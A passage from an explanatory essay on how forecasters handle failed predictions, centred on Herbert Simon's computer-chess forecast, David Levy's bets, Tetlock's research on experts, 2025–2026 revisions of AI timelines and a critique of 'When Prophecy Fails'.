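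Levy had no serious opponent for most of the ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he explains that he saw no point in a formal match until 1977, when the program Chess 4.5 began doing well. He won the deciding match against its successor, Chess 4.7, in Toronto in August and September 1978. Chesspedia gives the score as 3½ to 1½, while other accounts give 4½ to 1½. The program had one win and one draw in both versions, which differ only on whether there was a sixth game.

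Levy wrote the letter because people kept asking him whether the losers had paid. McCarthy, Michie and Papert had paid "promptly and with good sportsmanship", but Kozdrowicki had not, despite a number of telephone calls and letters. Levy does not report that any of the four argued that the terms had been unfair or that the date was only a little early.

McCarthy could have made a better case for the timing defense than Simon. Deep Thought beat Levy by four games to none in 1989, 21 years after McCarthy and Levy made their bet. That was 2.1 times as long as McCarthy had predicted, compared with almost four times as long for Simon's prediction. McCarthy still paid, because the bet specified ten years, but his payment doesn't show whether he gave up the theory behind his prediction.

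Levy, who won the bet, wrote that the match had proved his 1968 assessment correct, but he conceded that his opponent was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. Caplan notes that Tetlock's experts very rarely conceded that they were almost wrong when they had been right, though those who had been wrong often said that they were almost right.

Levy made other bets and did not win them all. At a 1974 tournament he told the programmers of the chess program CHAOS that they could not make a computer play the rook and pawn against rook ending correctly within a year. They paid him $100 a year later, admitting that they had not even started. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, a programmer of the Soviet program Kaissa. The stakes were a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and the Soviet grandmaster Yuri Averbakh agreed to be the arbiter. Levy lost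 within about a year.

The first of these bets bears on Simon's belief that forecasts can galvanize a field. Ken Thompson, who later built the chess machine Belle with a colleague, was in the bar when Levy said that a computer would never play that ending. Thompson went up to his room, worked out that a computer could solve it completely with a stored table, and told Levy so the next day. Levy dismissed the idea. Thompson recalled that he went home and worked on endings for probably about ten years. This is a clear case, by Thompson's own account, of a pessimistic forecast setting someone to work on computer chess.

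### Forecasters who revised their dates in 2025 and 2026

A forecaster can also revise a date before it falls due. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025. At the end of that year, the group's new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old one had, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up AI research less in the meantime.

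On 10 November 2026 the group moved its dates much earlier. In "Q3.5 Timelines Update", all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before this revision, the author who expected it soonest had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. A year earlier, the same factor had led the group to move its dates later.

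Others also moved their forecasts earlier that month. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in "'I was seriously wrong'". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

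These forecasters changed their minds before the dates they had predicted. Simon could have done the same in 1963, when he was already calling machine chess mediocre.

The direction of the revisions also matters. If a forecaster's dates reflect the evidence fairly, new evidence should sometimes move them later and sometimes earlier, because anyone who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now. Researchers who predict every year that a computer will be chess champion in ten years fail this test, because their dates only move later. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions, which is a good sign, though a weak one after only two revisions. Revising in both directions also doesn't show that the latest dates are right. In 1993 Robert Hyatt gave a clear technical reason for moving his chess date to 2010 or later, but Deep Blue won in 1997.

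The project also stated a condition for its 2027 forecast, which Simon neglected to do for his predictions. The forecast holds "barring a substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies slow development and the date passes without the predicted result, the group can fairly say that its condition was not met. People may argue over what counts as "substantial", because the condition includes no number.

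### *When Prophecy Fails*

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of people whose prediction failed. The psychologists and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman from the Chicago area who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. No flood or saucer came. According to the book, the most committed members then believed more strongly than before and began looking for converts. Festinger and his colleagues explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who had left jobs and homes for the belief would have found it painful to give up, so they sought reassurance by persuading others.

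In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives and found that the book misreported what happened. The group had been trying to win converts well before the predicted date. Afterward Martin recanted, the members soon gave up their beliefs, and the group broke up. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority within the group and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax. Kelly concludes that the book's central claims are false and that the researchers knew it. If he is right, the book gives little support to the idea that Simon grew surer of himself because he had been wrong.

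His criticism concerns one case, and psychologists have tested cognitive dissonance in many other ways. But it does make Martin's followers a poor model of how people normally respond to a failed prediction. Tetlock's much less dramatic results are a better guide. Most of his experts changed their views in the right direction after a failure, but not far enough.

Simon does not fit the 1956 account in any case. He made his boldest forecast, that machines would be able to do any work a person can do, in 1960, when none of his predictions had yet failed. His predictions after 1967 were more cautious. He also kept discussing the subject, unlike Martin's followers, who dropped it.

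Tetlock said on *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs usually belong to a political or theoretical movement whose members help them come up with excuses, and this may apply to Simon. Papert's long memo of January 1968 is an example of such help. But the doubts of Berliner and McCorduck show that not everyone in the movement around Simon was loyal.

### Where Simon did better and worse than the usual pattern

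Unlike Tetlock's experts, Simon put a number on his error. He said he was "off by a factor of four," which gave Stewart's readers the size of the miss and a new date they could check. He even called his explanation an alibi, which invites doubt.

Simon's 1996 remark about brute force was even more unusual. The Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007) summarizes a talk in which Tetlock complained that experts who had been wrong never said "I evidently had the wrong theory". Instead, they said that events had almost gone their way, or that theirs was the right mistake to make. Simon did not go as far as Tetlock would have liked, but he named the mistaken assumption behind the date he had predicted.

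On the other hand, Simon took much longer than McCarthy, Michie and Papert, who had settled with Levy within about five months of the match. His numerical admission came more than 26 years after his deadline. By then machines had been beating grandmasters for six years, and he risked little by admitting the error. His 1996 concession does not seem to have changed his overall verdict, given what he wrote to Rapaport two years later. And by counting the other three predictions as successes, he avoided learning anything from them. In his interview with Stewart, he said that people do best when they "draw lessons from the bumps and bruises they get" in the real world. He was talking about the need for experiments in computer science, but the same advice would have helped him as a forecaster.

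Some of this judgment may be unfair, because the evidence about Simon is much poorer than Tetlock's. Tetlock had thousands of forecasts, with probabilities he had recorded beforehand. The evidence about Simon consists of four predictions without probabilities, a few remarks to journalists, one email, and recollections that people such as Coles and Berliner wrote down many years later. A reporter who asks an old man about a famous mistake is likely to get a quick, quotable answer, which editors then shorten. Simon himself distrusted interviews as evidence. He told Stewart that test scores and grades beat interviewers' judgments "every time" when a university predicts how students will do.

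Nobody can work out what share of the required change Simon made, or be certain that he was a hedgehog. He sounds like one when he tells Stewart that creativity is just problem-solving, and that intuition, insight and recognition are all the same thing. But Tetlock classified people by their answers to a questionnaire, which Simon never filled in, and Simon did serious work in political science, economics, psychology and computing, as few hedgehogs have. He may also have used the defenses missing from his public statements in private. Letters from 1967 and 1968, when the failure was fresh and he had not yet settled on an explanation, would be better evidence than what he told a reporter a quarter of a century later.
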